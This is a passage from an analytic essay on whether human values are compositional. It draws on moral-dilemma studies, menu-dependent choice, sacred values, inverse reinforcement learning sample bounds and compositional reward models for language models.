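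Statisticians call this number an *average marginal component effect*. Because the website generated dilemmas at random, researchers can calculate the average without assuming that the factors add up. But the average doesn't show how factors interact. Suppose the preference for the young were 98 points when the young characters crossed legally and zero when they didn't, and the two kinds of dilemma were equally common. The average would be 49 points. It would fall if the website showed young people crossing illegally more often, even if nobody's values changed. Adding up average effects to predict the verdict in a particular dilemma therefore assumes additivity without testing it.

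The visitors also chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They had to favour one side, and when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating both sides equally, people often preferred it. A component can therefore seem to have weight only because the question forces people to use it.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used part of the same data to find out what a simple model misses. Their method has four steps:

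1. Fit a simple model that adds up a value for each character on each side, then predicts how often people will spare that side.
2. Train a neural network on the same decisions, without requiring it to add anything up.
3. Find the dilemmas on which the two models disagree most.
4. Look for a principle that explains the disagreement, add it to the simple model, and repeat.

Researchers usually improve a model by looking at where it disagrees with the data. But in a dataset of millions of dilemmas, each may have only a few answers, so the model's largest errors will often be noise. A neural network trained on the whole dataset is a better guide than those few answers to how people would usually answer a given dilemma.

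The researchers improved the simple model by adding principles about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. They also confirmed several patterns in new experiments, including that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the humans are criminals, and that they hold illegal crossing against children less than against adults.

Both patterns are interactions, so they are evidence that the weight of a moral factor can depend on the others, at least in people's judgements, as Kagan argued it might. But a few such principles improved predictions across a huge number of possible dilemmas. We would expect this if the judgements follow a fairly short rule with some interactions, but not if every dilemma were a special case, as a bold particularist like Dancy might think. The main limitation is that the model describes the pooled answers of many people, and pooling can create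 interactions that no individual has.

### When other options change the choice

So far, each option has had a value that depends only on its own features. Suppose someone is choosing between job A, which has high pay and long hours, and job B, which has low pay and short hours. Adding a third job should not change which of these two the person prefers. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, discuss several ways in which it does:

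- In the *attraction effect*, adding a job that is slightly worse than A in both pay and hours makes people more likely to choose A.
- In the *compromise effect*, adding a job with even higher pay and even longer hours makes A the middle option, and more people choose it.
- In the *similarity effect*, adding a job very like A takes more choices from A than from B, as a third candidate can split the vote for a similar one.

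These are called *context effects*. The similarity effect isn't much of a problem for fixed weights, because it can arise in a group even if no one's weights change. If half the people want high pay and half want short hours, two well-paid jobs will split the first half's choices and job B will keep all of the second half's.

The attraction effect is more troubling, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when they described options with numbers, but usually not when people saw pictures of the options or tasted them. Numbers make it easy to see that one option is worse than another in every respect, which may give people a reason for their choice that they would seldom have outside a laboratory.

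An extra option can also give people information about the other options. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon when a restaurant offers only salmon and steak, but switches to steak on learning that it also serves snails and frogs' legs. The longer menu suggests that the chef can cook a good steak, so the diner expects a better steak than before, although their values haven't changed.

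Tomlinson and Benson developed a model, the *linear context logit*, in which the weights themselves depend on the menu. The weight of each feature is a base weight plus an adjustment that depends on the average features of all the options. They illustrate it with restaurants that have scores for price, speed of service and wine:

| | Price | Speed | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 |
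| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The diner's base weights are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. Each extra point in the average price of the menu lowers the weight of speed by 1 and raises the weight of wine by 1.

If only Burger Express and Steak Deluxe are available, the average price is 0 and the base weights apply. Burger Express is worth 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and Steak Deluxe is worth −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. In this model the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so the diner picks Burger Express 88% of the time and Steak Deluxe 12%.

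Adding Château Caviar raises the average price to 1/3, which lowers the weight of speed to 2/3 and raises the weight of wine to 4/3. Burger Express is now worth 1, Steak Deluxe 1/3 and Château Caviar −1/3, and the chances of choosing them are 56%, 29% and 15%. Opening a third restaurant has made Steak Deluxe more than twice as popular. With fixed weights, a new restaurant could only take customers away from the other two.

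This model calculates a restaurant's value from its own features and the average features of the restaurants on the menu. With three features, the same 12 numbers, three base weights and nine possible adjustments, cover every menu. Whether this counts as compositional depends on whether the menu is part of the situation someone is valuing. If it is, the model contains interactions between the features of an option and the features of its surroundings.

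Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to existing records of choices. People who saw more hotels on sale seemed willing to pay more, and people who had more oily kinds of sushi to choose from were more averse to oiliness. They stress that these findings are correlations. For example, travellers who search for luxury hotels will see menus full of hotels with many stars and also pay more, even if the menu has no effect on them.

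Experiments in which researchers choose the menus avoid this problem. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks had to value each gamble separately, while others could use information about both gambles at once. The networks that could use both predicted choices better, so the value of a gamble seems to depend on the alternative.

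The researchers then found a simpler model that did almost as well. It contains two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the pair of gambles determines how much each counts. As with the restaurants, a rule describes how the weights change.

The data came from people working online for small payments. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on these choices predicted laboratory choices poorly, apparently because the online participants answered less consistently. The exact form of the model may therefore not hold elsewhere, although many smaller experiments have found context effects in risky choice.

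### Values that people refuse to trade

A weighted sum implies that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important, so that its members refuse even to compare it with ordinary goods such as money.

In a 2000 study, Tetlock and colleagues told people about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. People condemned him if he refused to pay for saving the boy. Their placing a large weight on the boy's life would explain this. But they also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, people thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

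Careful thought is therefore not separable in these judgements, because it counts for the administrator in one case and against him in the other. This pattern can be described by a short rule that careful thought is good unless it means weighing a life against money.

If people really gave a sacred value infinite weight, they would rank options by that value first and use everything else only to break ties. Such a ranking is compositional, and its components are separable. But it violates the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem, because no sum of money could make up for even the smallest loss of the sacred value. If both money and the sacred value can vary continuously, no utility function can represent the ranking.

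People's preferences are probably not this extreme. Hospitals limit what they spend on saving lives, and parents who call their children's lives priceless still accept the small risk of driving them to the cinema. Tetlock also found that people object less to such trade-offs when someone presents them differently, for example by pointing out that the money could save other patients. People may refuse because they follow a rule about what can be compared openly, rather than because of how much they value each thing.

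Offers of money can even backfire. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred. Among people who held it sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased their anger and support for violence. Money makes most deals more attractive, so this is another component whose effect can reverse depending on the rest of the deal.

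One could restore additivity by saying that the offer adds an insult that outweighs the benefit of the money. Like other redescriptions, this is informative only if it predicts new cases. One testable prediction is that people will mind less if the same money comes as part of an apology, because it then no longer looks like a price.

### Are there different kinds of value?

These results lend some support to the broader argument that human values are too varied for a single utility function to capture. A liking for chocolate, a religious taboo on certain foods, a social norm about sharing and a reflex of disgust all affect what someone eats. They come from different psychological mechanisms and differ in how much people inherit them or learn them from others, how they change with age, how much people exaggerate them in public, and whether people will trade them for other things. According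 to this argument, giving each a number and adding them up loses information that matters for predicting what people want.

Most of these differences don't bear on how values combine. An inherited preference and one picked up from friends can still add up, and public exaggeration makes values hard to measure however they combine. The exception is people's willingness to trade one value for another, because if some values rule options out and others only make them more or less attractive, a single weighted sum is the wrong rule.

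A two-stage rule might be better, in which a person first discards the options that break a taboo and then ranks the rest by a weighted sum. This rule is still short, but it depends on knowing which values are taboos and which can be traded off. Having different kinds of values could therefore make a composition rule easier to state, because "taboos are not for sale" covers many combinations of taboos and prices that would otherwise each need a separate interaction term.

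There is also evidence that different kinds of value share a mechanism. In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015) fitted a model only to choices between foods, and it accurately predicted decisions that set someone's own benefit against other people's. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that appetites and social preferences need separate theories. But the same model of how people reach a decision could apply to both even if the values that enter it combine differently. People also expect to make trade-offs when choosing food and when sharing benefits, so the study provides little evidence about taboos.

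### Which kinds of compositionality the evidence supports

| Evidence | Additive? | Separable? | Does a short rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods and paintings | Roughly, for the part that researchers can predict | Little direct evidence in people | Yes, but for foods it explains only about a fifth of the variation |
| Impressions of people | No | No | Yes |
| Moral dilemmas | No | Doubtful | Yes, for the pooled answers |
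| Choices that depend on the menu | No | No, if the menu is a component | Yes, if the rule includes the menu |
| Sacred values | No | No | Possibly, but the rules remain untested on new combinations |

Only the first row supports additivity, and its studies were unlikely to reveal interactions because their items all had the same features, differed in degree and involved no taboos. The studies in the other rows looked for failures of simple rules, often with materials designed to produce them, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are in everyday choices.

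The evidence therefore suggests that human values are compositional with interactions in the areas researchers have studied most, and that a weighted sum is often a useful approximation. The evidence about individuals is much weaker, because most of the data on moral dilemmas and gambles describe what groups choose, and the two studies that fitted each person separately had 23 and six participants. None of the studies tested substitution by swapping parts that a person values equally, so many people's values could contain exceptions like the silent cousin that nobody has looked for.

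## Would compositional values need less human data to learn?

If someone's values are compositional, an AI system that learns the components and the rule for combining them should need fewer human judgements than one that learns the value of each whole separately. The saving is clear when every new situation rearranges familiar components, as the job offers did, but less clear when a situation contains something new or the system hasn't been told what the components are.

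### Outcomes that people never act on

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) introduces the *value generalization problem* with the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people would hate to find one, but few have ever had a chance to show this through their behaviour. People care about far more outcomes than they ever act on, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict most of their values from a small sample.

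Much research on learning values uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from what someone does. This is difficult because the same behaviour can fit several reward functions. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system with earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably made a mistake. But even a system that interprets all of Ben's behaviour correctly may have no evidence of how he feels about scorpions.

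Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard from what people with similar tastes listen to. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for values in general. Many of them depend on personal circumstances that few other people share, and there are no precedents for a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows with a system's power, because a system that can change much more of the world has to predict how people would value many more outcomes than one that only picks the next song.

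### Inferring one value from another

He answers that most values are instrumental. People want many things because of the results they expect from them, so a system can infer the value of one outcome from the values of others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values being healthy and not being stung.

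In his formula, the value of an outcome o is the value it has for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x's happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o doesn't occur:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)].

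The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 0.3 without a vaccine and 0.1 with it, and she dislikes the jab itself, which is worth −2 to her. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

- With the vaccine, the expected value from flu is −100 × 0.1 = −10.
- Without it, the expected value is −100 × 0.3 = −30.
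- The impact of the vaccine is therefore −10 − (−30) = 20.
- Being vaccinated is worth −2 + 20 = 18.

If Miriam knew she was already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk, and being vaccinated would be worth −2. The formula predicts how her preference would change in circumstances where nobody has observed her.

People can also infer values from actions. Someone who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then that she would probably rather not share a lift with a colleague who has it. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning system might infer only that she finds vaccination rewarding. That explains what she did, but it gives no reason to expect her to avoid the colleague, and it might lead the system to offer her more jabs than she needs.

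The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine would cause. Frail people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch the flu, so vaccinated people could catch it more often than unvaccinated people even if the vaccine works. De Font-Reaulx therefore has the person imagine intervening to bring about o without changing its causes.

The formula is an additive composition rule because it sums the effects of an outcome. Like other additive rules, it misses the value of combinations. Bacchus and Grove's agent, for example, prefers health and wealth to occur together, but the formula gives no value to a change that only makes them do so, because the probability of each stays the same. Listing "healthy and wealthy" as a further outcome with its own value fixes this. One also has to avoid counting an effect twice. If the −100 for flu already includes a week of missed work, missed work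 can't also be listed as a separate effect of the vaccine.

### What the formula leaves to be learned

Most of the structure in this example comes from Miriam's beliefs. The only values in it are the −100 and the −2, and a system can't calculate either from the formula. Suppose someone has five basic values, and a thousand other outcomes matter to them only through their effects on those five. To learn what the person wants, a system then needs five numbers instead of a thousand. But it may also need up to 5,000 beliefs about how much each outcome affects each basic value. People share many of these beliefs, so a system could learn those from textbooks and news reports. The system therefore needs less data about the person's values, but only if it already knows a lot about the world.

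The amount of data needed also depends on how many basic values there are. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but his list of things people value includes fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of tigers and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Someone may want tigers to survive because they attract tourists, or simply want there to be tigers. If people value many of the things on the list for their own sake, r has many entries and a system has to learn each of them separately.

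The scorpion example doesn't help settle this, because nearly everyone dislikes scorpions and a crude statistical method would also predict the cousin's attitude. An unprecedented catastrophe is a better example, because nobody has data on it and yet we can predict that people would want to avoid it. But a catastrophe that kills millions damages almost everything people care about, so almost any weights give the right answer. A drug that removes grief would be a harder case. It reduces suffering, may weaken people's attachment to those they have lost, and might be good or bad in itself. A system that knows a person values both comfort and attachment can't predict from that alone which they would choose.

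False beliefs also make values harder to infer. Suppose Miriam wrongly thinks the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.4. She then values the vaccine at −2 − 10 = −12, so she refuses it. A system that assumed her beliefs were accurate would have to explain the refusal by her values. Given also that the jab itself was worth −2 to her, it would infer that she rated the flu no worse than −10, and it might not warn her about the colleague in the lift. To avoid this, the system has to learn her beliefs as well as her values, often from the same behaviour.

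Even a system that correctly learns both what a person wants and what they would want if they knew the facts has to decide which to act on. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they think it has a negligible effect on their health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke or act on what they would want if informed. More data about the smoker wouldn't answer that question.

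### Values that spread by association

A rival account, which draws on neuroscience and machine learning, holds that people acquire most of their values from the culture around them, and that values spread between concepts that occur together. It works roughly as follows:

1. The brain learns to predict what it will see, hear and read. In doing so it forms concepts, and concepts that occur in similar contexts end up close together, as words do inside a language model.
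2. Rewards such as food, comfort and praise make some of these concepts feel good or bad.
3. The feeling extends to nearby concepts, including ones that no reward has ever followed.

On this account, a person can come to like B because they like A and constantly hear the two mentioned together, even if neither affects the other. This would explain why people's views on logically unrelated political questions often go together, why propaganda can work by repetition alone, and why people's values change when they join a new group. Habits can persist after the values behind them have changed, and behaviour is then a poor guide to what someone values now.

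The account is speculative. It assumes that food, warmth and other basic rewards lose most of their influence once people are comfortable, leaving culture to shape what they value. One critic replies that the desire to impress one's friends is as basic as hunger and persists after people have eaten. The account's defender accepts that status is directly rewarding, but points out that what earns status differs from one group to another. The same critic doubts that words matter much, because people easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other. The defender answers that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in general, whether or not someone can put them into words.

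The two accounts make different predictions about how people value new things. Suppose a company develops a nasal spray of harmless bacteria that protects against flu exactly as well as the vaccine, and Miriam believes this. If she doesn't mind the spray any more than the jab, it is worth 18 to her on the instrumental account. On the association account, its value depends on which concepts she associates it with. If it takes three quarters of its value from vaccines, at 18, and one quarter from germs, at −40, it is worth 13.5 − 10 = 3.5. An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by changing what people believe about the spray without changing its associations, and vice versa.

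| Change | If value depends on believed effects | If value spreads by association |
|---|---|---|
| People learn that the spray doesn't prevent flu | Its value falls below zero | Little changes at first |
| People repeatedly see the spray beside pictures of dirt, but believe the same things about it | Nothing changes | Its value falls |
| The company removes "bacteria" from the name, and everyone knows the contents are the same | Nothing changes | Its value rises |

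Both accounts could be partly true. Association might determine what people value for its own sake, while beliefs about cause and effect determine the rest.

Association doesn't require values to be compositional. Values would be additive if the position of a whole were the sum of the positions of its parts and goodness were a weighted sum of the coordinates. The score of a + b would then be the score of a plus the score of b. But the account guarantees neither condition. For example, "quiet with the cousin" could lie close to an unpleasant memory that neither quiet nor the cousin brings to mind alone.

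Association could still reduce the data needed. A system trained on a lot of human writing might arrange concepts much as people do, and could then use a few judgements to infer how people value many related concepts. But it would also learn people's prejudices this way. If Miriam dislikes the spray only because of the word "bacteria", a system that correctly predicts her dislike may still serve her badly by hiding the spray from her.

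### Components that come apart

Both accounts assume that familiar concepts still apply in new situations. One objection to building values from parts is that these concepts may not apply, because people's concepts fit the circumstances in which they learned them. For example, people understand "prevent human suffering" now, but its meaning would be unclear if there were copies of human minds, or minds that were partly human and partly machine.

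More data of the ordinary kind wouldn't help. For example, when a person dies today, their body stops working and their memories are lost. Suppose people value this at −100. Since the two losses always occur together, every rule in the table below fits the evidence, however much there is. The rules would give different values if it became possible to copy someone's memories before their body fails.

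| Rule | Body and memories both lost | Body lost, memories copied |
|---|---|---|
| Only the body matters | −100 | −100 |
| Only memories matter | −100 | 0 |
| Both matter equally | −100 | −50 |

Here a single component, death, has split into two. Components that used to be independent can also become mixed. Suppose we want an AI system to act on the decisions of people who are well informed and free from pressure. These requirements seem separate in everyday life, but a message such as "Leave now or your child will die" may be both the most important fact and the strongest possible pressure. The system also has to choose which facts to present, and that depends on what matters. For example, whether it should mention a plan's effects on insects depends partly on whether their suffering counts, a question it was supposed to leave to people.

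According to the objection, we therefore can't divide the problem of giving AI systems good objectives into parts, solve each one and combine the solutions. Any solution would still need a way to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. A powerful system would also encounter such cases more often than people do, because searching hard for high scores tends to lead it to unusual situations.

This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of components, but it doesn't show that values aren't compositional. If an additive rule holds for the body and memories, one new judgement gives both scores. Someone who rates losing both at −100 and losing the body alone at −70 must rate losing the memories at −30. The structure would still save data once people had noticed that the two can be lost separately. But nobody can collect the judgement before then, and people may have no settled answer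 when the case arises.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* goes further, arguing that AI systems can learn human values only if those values have few dimensions. It suggests that evolution made this possible by steering human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. On this view, people's inconsistency is a good sign, because we would expect it from a system that compresses many considerations into a few signals.

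The post supports the claim with a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do equally well without knowing the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, for example whether the car has just hit another car and which lane it is in:

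R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each feature φ lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights w sum to at most 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps ahead hardly matter.

Because the rule is additive, the total reward from a way of driving depends only on the discounted total of each feature. A learner whose totals match the expert's will earn what the expert earns, whatever the weights are. The algorithm exploits this:

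1. Estimate the expert's feature totals by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Find the weights on which the expert most clearly beats every way of driving that the learner has tried so far.
3. Work out the best way of driving for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no weights give the expert an advantage larger than a small tolerance. Some mixture of the collected ways of driving then nearly matches the expert's totals.

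Abbeel and Ng proved that m demonstrations are enough if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features, ε is how far the learner's expected total reward may fall short of the expert's, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The logarithm is the natural one. The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε(1 − γ) is 0.001, and its square is one millionth. The calculation is then

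- for 10 features, 20 million × log(400) = 20 million × 5.99, or about 120 million demonstrations;
- for 1,000 features, 2 billion × log(40,000) = 2 billion × 10.6, or about 21 billion demonstrations.

The larger number is about 177 times the smaller, a ratio the post rounds to 200. The post concludes that we are doomed if learning values takes 20 billion samples, but may have a chance if values have few dimensions.

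These figures are based on a very strict tolerance. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but with a reward of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so 0.1 is one thousandth of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would be ε = 10, for which the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

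More importantly, the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. With the post's settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but in the experiment the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few. The comparison is inexact because the experiment measured performance as a fraction of the expert's. In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned to imitate each of five styles from two minutes of driving, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The researchers could judge the imitations only by eye and by comparing feature totals, since nobody had written down a true reward function.

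The grid experiment provides some direct evidence that compositional structure saves data. A rival program that copied the expert's action in squares the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than the program that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features. The weighted-sum program learned even faster when the researchers specified which regions had any reward, which typically left about six or seven of the 64 features. But the reward in this experiment really was additive, and the program was given both the features and the effects of its actions.

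### Does the number of features matter so much?

Later work removes most of the 177-fold difference. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, studied almost the same problem and proved that

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough, where ε′ is one third of ε if other sources of error are negligible. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. The table applies both formulas with the post's settings. Its middle rows use the number of scores needed to describe ten components with four levels each, first with an additive rule and then with every pairwise interaction. (An interaction can count as a feature here, as long as someone has specified it in advance.)

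| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 30 (additive rule) | 425 million | 128 million |
| 435 (all pairwise interactions) | 8.5 billion | 176 million |
| 1,000 | 21 billion | 191 million |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 now requires less than twice as many demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to the earlier algorithm, so the improvement seems to come from a better proof rather than a better algorithm.

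The proofs differ in how accurately the learner has to know each feature total. Abbeel and Ng limited the straight-line distance between the learner's estimates and the true totals. Small errors in many features add up to a large distance, so with k features, each estimate has to be √k times more accurate. Since halving an error takes four times as many demonstrations, this multiplies the number of demonstrations by k. But the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't be larger than the largest error in any one feature. The allowed error for each feature can therefore stay the same however many features there are. The logarithm remains because more features make it more likely that at least one estimate will be badly wrong by chance.

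Syed and Schapire assume the learner is told which features are good and which are bad. If it isn't, it can list every feature twice, once with its sign reversed. This raises the figure for 1,000 features only from 191 million to about 203 million.

The post's argument still partly holds if additional features make more things matter instead of dividing the same total weight among more features. Suppose each of ten features has a weight of 0.1, and we add 990 more with the same weight. The weights now sum to 100 instead of 1. To keep the same absolute tolerance, the learner needs estimates 100 times as accurate, which takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the total weight, the learner does not need this increase. Which tolerance is right depends on how much a fixed loss matters to someone who cares about more things.

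A learner can also stay within a tolerance for the total error while completely missing something people value. If 1,000 features have equal weights of 0.001, each contributes at most 0.1 to the discounted total. A learner could get one feature entirely wrong all the time and still meet the post's strict tolerance. With ε = 10, it could get 100 features entirely wrong.

Both theorems guarantee good performance only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and neither guarantees that the learner finds the right weights, so neither solves the value generalization problem. A driver who never has a reason to leave the right-hand lane reveals little about which lane they would choose if that lane closed. A learner may therefore need few demonstrations to imitate someone in familiar situations, but to learn what that person would want in new situations, it needs data that ordinary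 demonstrations don't contain, however many there are.

### Few dimensions or a short description

The theorems also assume that someone has already supplied the features. k counts the weights a learner has to find, but not the work of learning what the features are. Suppose a person cares only about how just an outcome is. Their values have one dimension, but a system with no concept of justice would need a long explanation before it could use that one weight. The total length of the shortest explanation is the *description length* of the person's values.

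The critic who compared goodness with "elephant", in a comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, was drawing this distinction. He was answering a commenter who had cited research on emergent misalignment. That commenter partly agreed, but argued that a model's understanding of goodness can't take up much space, because fairly small models have it. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes and contains much else besides. The model's own idea of goodness must therefore fit in less than 8 gigabytes, but that idea may be simpler than any person's.

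The post also cites studies of the principal components of preference data, in which a few directions capture much of the variation in people's choices. These studies are also evidence about dimensions, and the same distinction applies.

It applies to the argument from evolution too. The critic accepted that the brain's built-in reward signals may be fairly simple, but denied that this makes the values people learn from them simple, because what someone learns also depends on their long and particular experience. In his view, human values aren't especially simple, although they don't fill all the spare capacity of a human brain. The post's author conceded that each dimension could have a long description, but not an arbitrarily long one.

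The amount of human data a system needs depends on the length of the description it still lacks. A yes-or-no judgement can at best halve the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen judgements can single out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. Suppose a system has already learned the concept of justice from ordinary writing, and justice is one of a million candidates for what someone cares about. Twenty judgements could then, in principle, be enough to identify it. A system without the concept would have to learn it from the judgements and would need many more.

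This estimate assumes that the judgements separate the candidates. "What is good for the person" and "what the person will approve of" are different concepts, and a language model has probably learned both. They agree on most everyday questions, so thousands of ordinary judgements might not separate them, but a single judgement could if it came from someone who had found out that a result they once approved of was bad for them.

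## What happens when a model of human preferences is built from parts?

A language model that already has concepts such as accuracy and clarity could score answers on each of them. Developers would then need human judgements only to learn how much each concept matters. Researchers have found that reward models built this way can do better than ordinary ones when there is little human data, but it is less clear that the concepts they use are the ones people care about.

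### How an ordinary reward model learns

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score R, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it is that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

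Developers usually start with a language model, add an output for the score, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For example, if the model scores two answers 2 and 1, it assigns a 27% probability to a person choosing the second. If the person did choose the second, training lowers the first score relative to the second.

This procedure does not divide the score into parts. The network can learn any interaction between features, but it can also learn accidental patterns in the data. If the preferred answers happen to be longer in most pairs, the model may reward length.

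### A score for each feature

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, replaced the single score with a weighted sum. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read, detailed enough or repetitive. The length of the answer is a fourteenth feature.
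2. The researchers rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They fit one weight per feature to the human choices by logistic regression, which uses the same formula as before but with R = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ₁₄r₁₄.

Each r is an answer's score on a feature, and each λ is a weight. In one example, a person asked what they could create with the programming language Java. One answer was that Java is for making applications that run on a computer, and another was just "Robots". The table shows how five of the features contribute to the comparison, with GPT-3.5 as the rater.

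| Feature | First answer | "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factual correctness | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Attention to context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, so on these five features alone the first answer has a 72% chance of being preferred. Factual correctness contributes the most. An ordinary reward model would give only the two total scores.

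### Better choices from little data

To compare the two kinds of reward model, Go and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt. They took the answer each reward model scored highest, and another language model, Claude 2, compared it with one chosen at random from the same 16. The feature ratings came from Flan-T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, and the ordinary reward model was a retrained copy of it.

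On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the responses that the weighted sum scored highest won 74.2% of the comparisons, while the ordinary model's top responses won 58.8%. On SHP, a dataset of questions and replies from Reddit, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the weighted sum's win rates were 81.0% on HH-RLHF and 67.2% on SHP, though the researchers ran that version only once.

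Go and colleagues used Claude 2 to judge these answers, and they acknowledge the lack of human judges as a limitation. They chose Claude 2 because it had not rated the features, but their instructions asked it about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and four of the 13 features cover almost exactly the same things. The win rates may therefore partly measure whether a reward model follows that list, rather than whether people would like the answers it picks.

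A second experiment tested the effect of heavier selection. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that exploit flaws in the score. To measure this, the researchers treated the preferences of a separate, more extensively trained reward model as the true ones. They trained both kinds of reward model to imitate it, then used each to select from up to 256 answers per prompt.

If a reward model is reliable, choosing from more answers should raise the true score along with the model's own score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two scores always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the conversations, the correlation was 0.926 for the weighted sum and 0.665 for the ordinary model. On Reddit, it was 0.928 for the weighted sum and 0.057 for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model's own score gave almost no indication of whether further selection was helping.

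The weighted sum also needed few comparisons to produce consistent scores. When Go and colleagues trained two copies on separate sets of comparisons, the copies' scores agreed closely once each set had more than about 500. Ordinary reward models trained in the same way agreed poorly. This fits the idea that compositional structure reduces the amount of human data needed. But two copies can agree and both be wrong, especially if both lack the same feature.

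The ordinary model was also at a disadvantage because it had to adjust billions of parameters using at most 20,000 comparisons. A reference model trained on a larger collection of preferences won 82.9% of its comparisons on the conversations, while the weighted sum won 74.2%. The experiment therefore supports using parts when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that they would help when data are plentiful.

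### How much do the parts contribute?

One of the 13 features, helpfulness, is close to an overall judgment of the answer. When Go and colleagues chose answers using only Flan-T5's helpfulness rating, those answers won 70.7% of the time.

| Features used | Win rate on the conversations |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward model) | 58.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 70.7% |
| Three features | 71.5% |
| Six features | 75.4% |
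| All fourteen | 74.2% |

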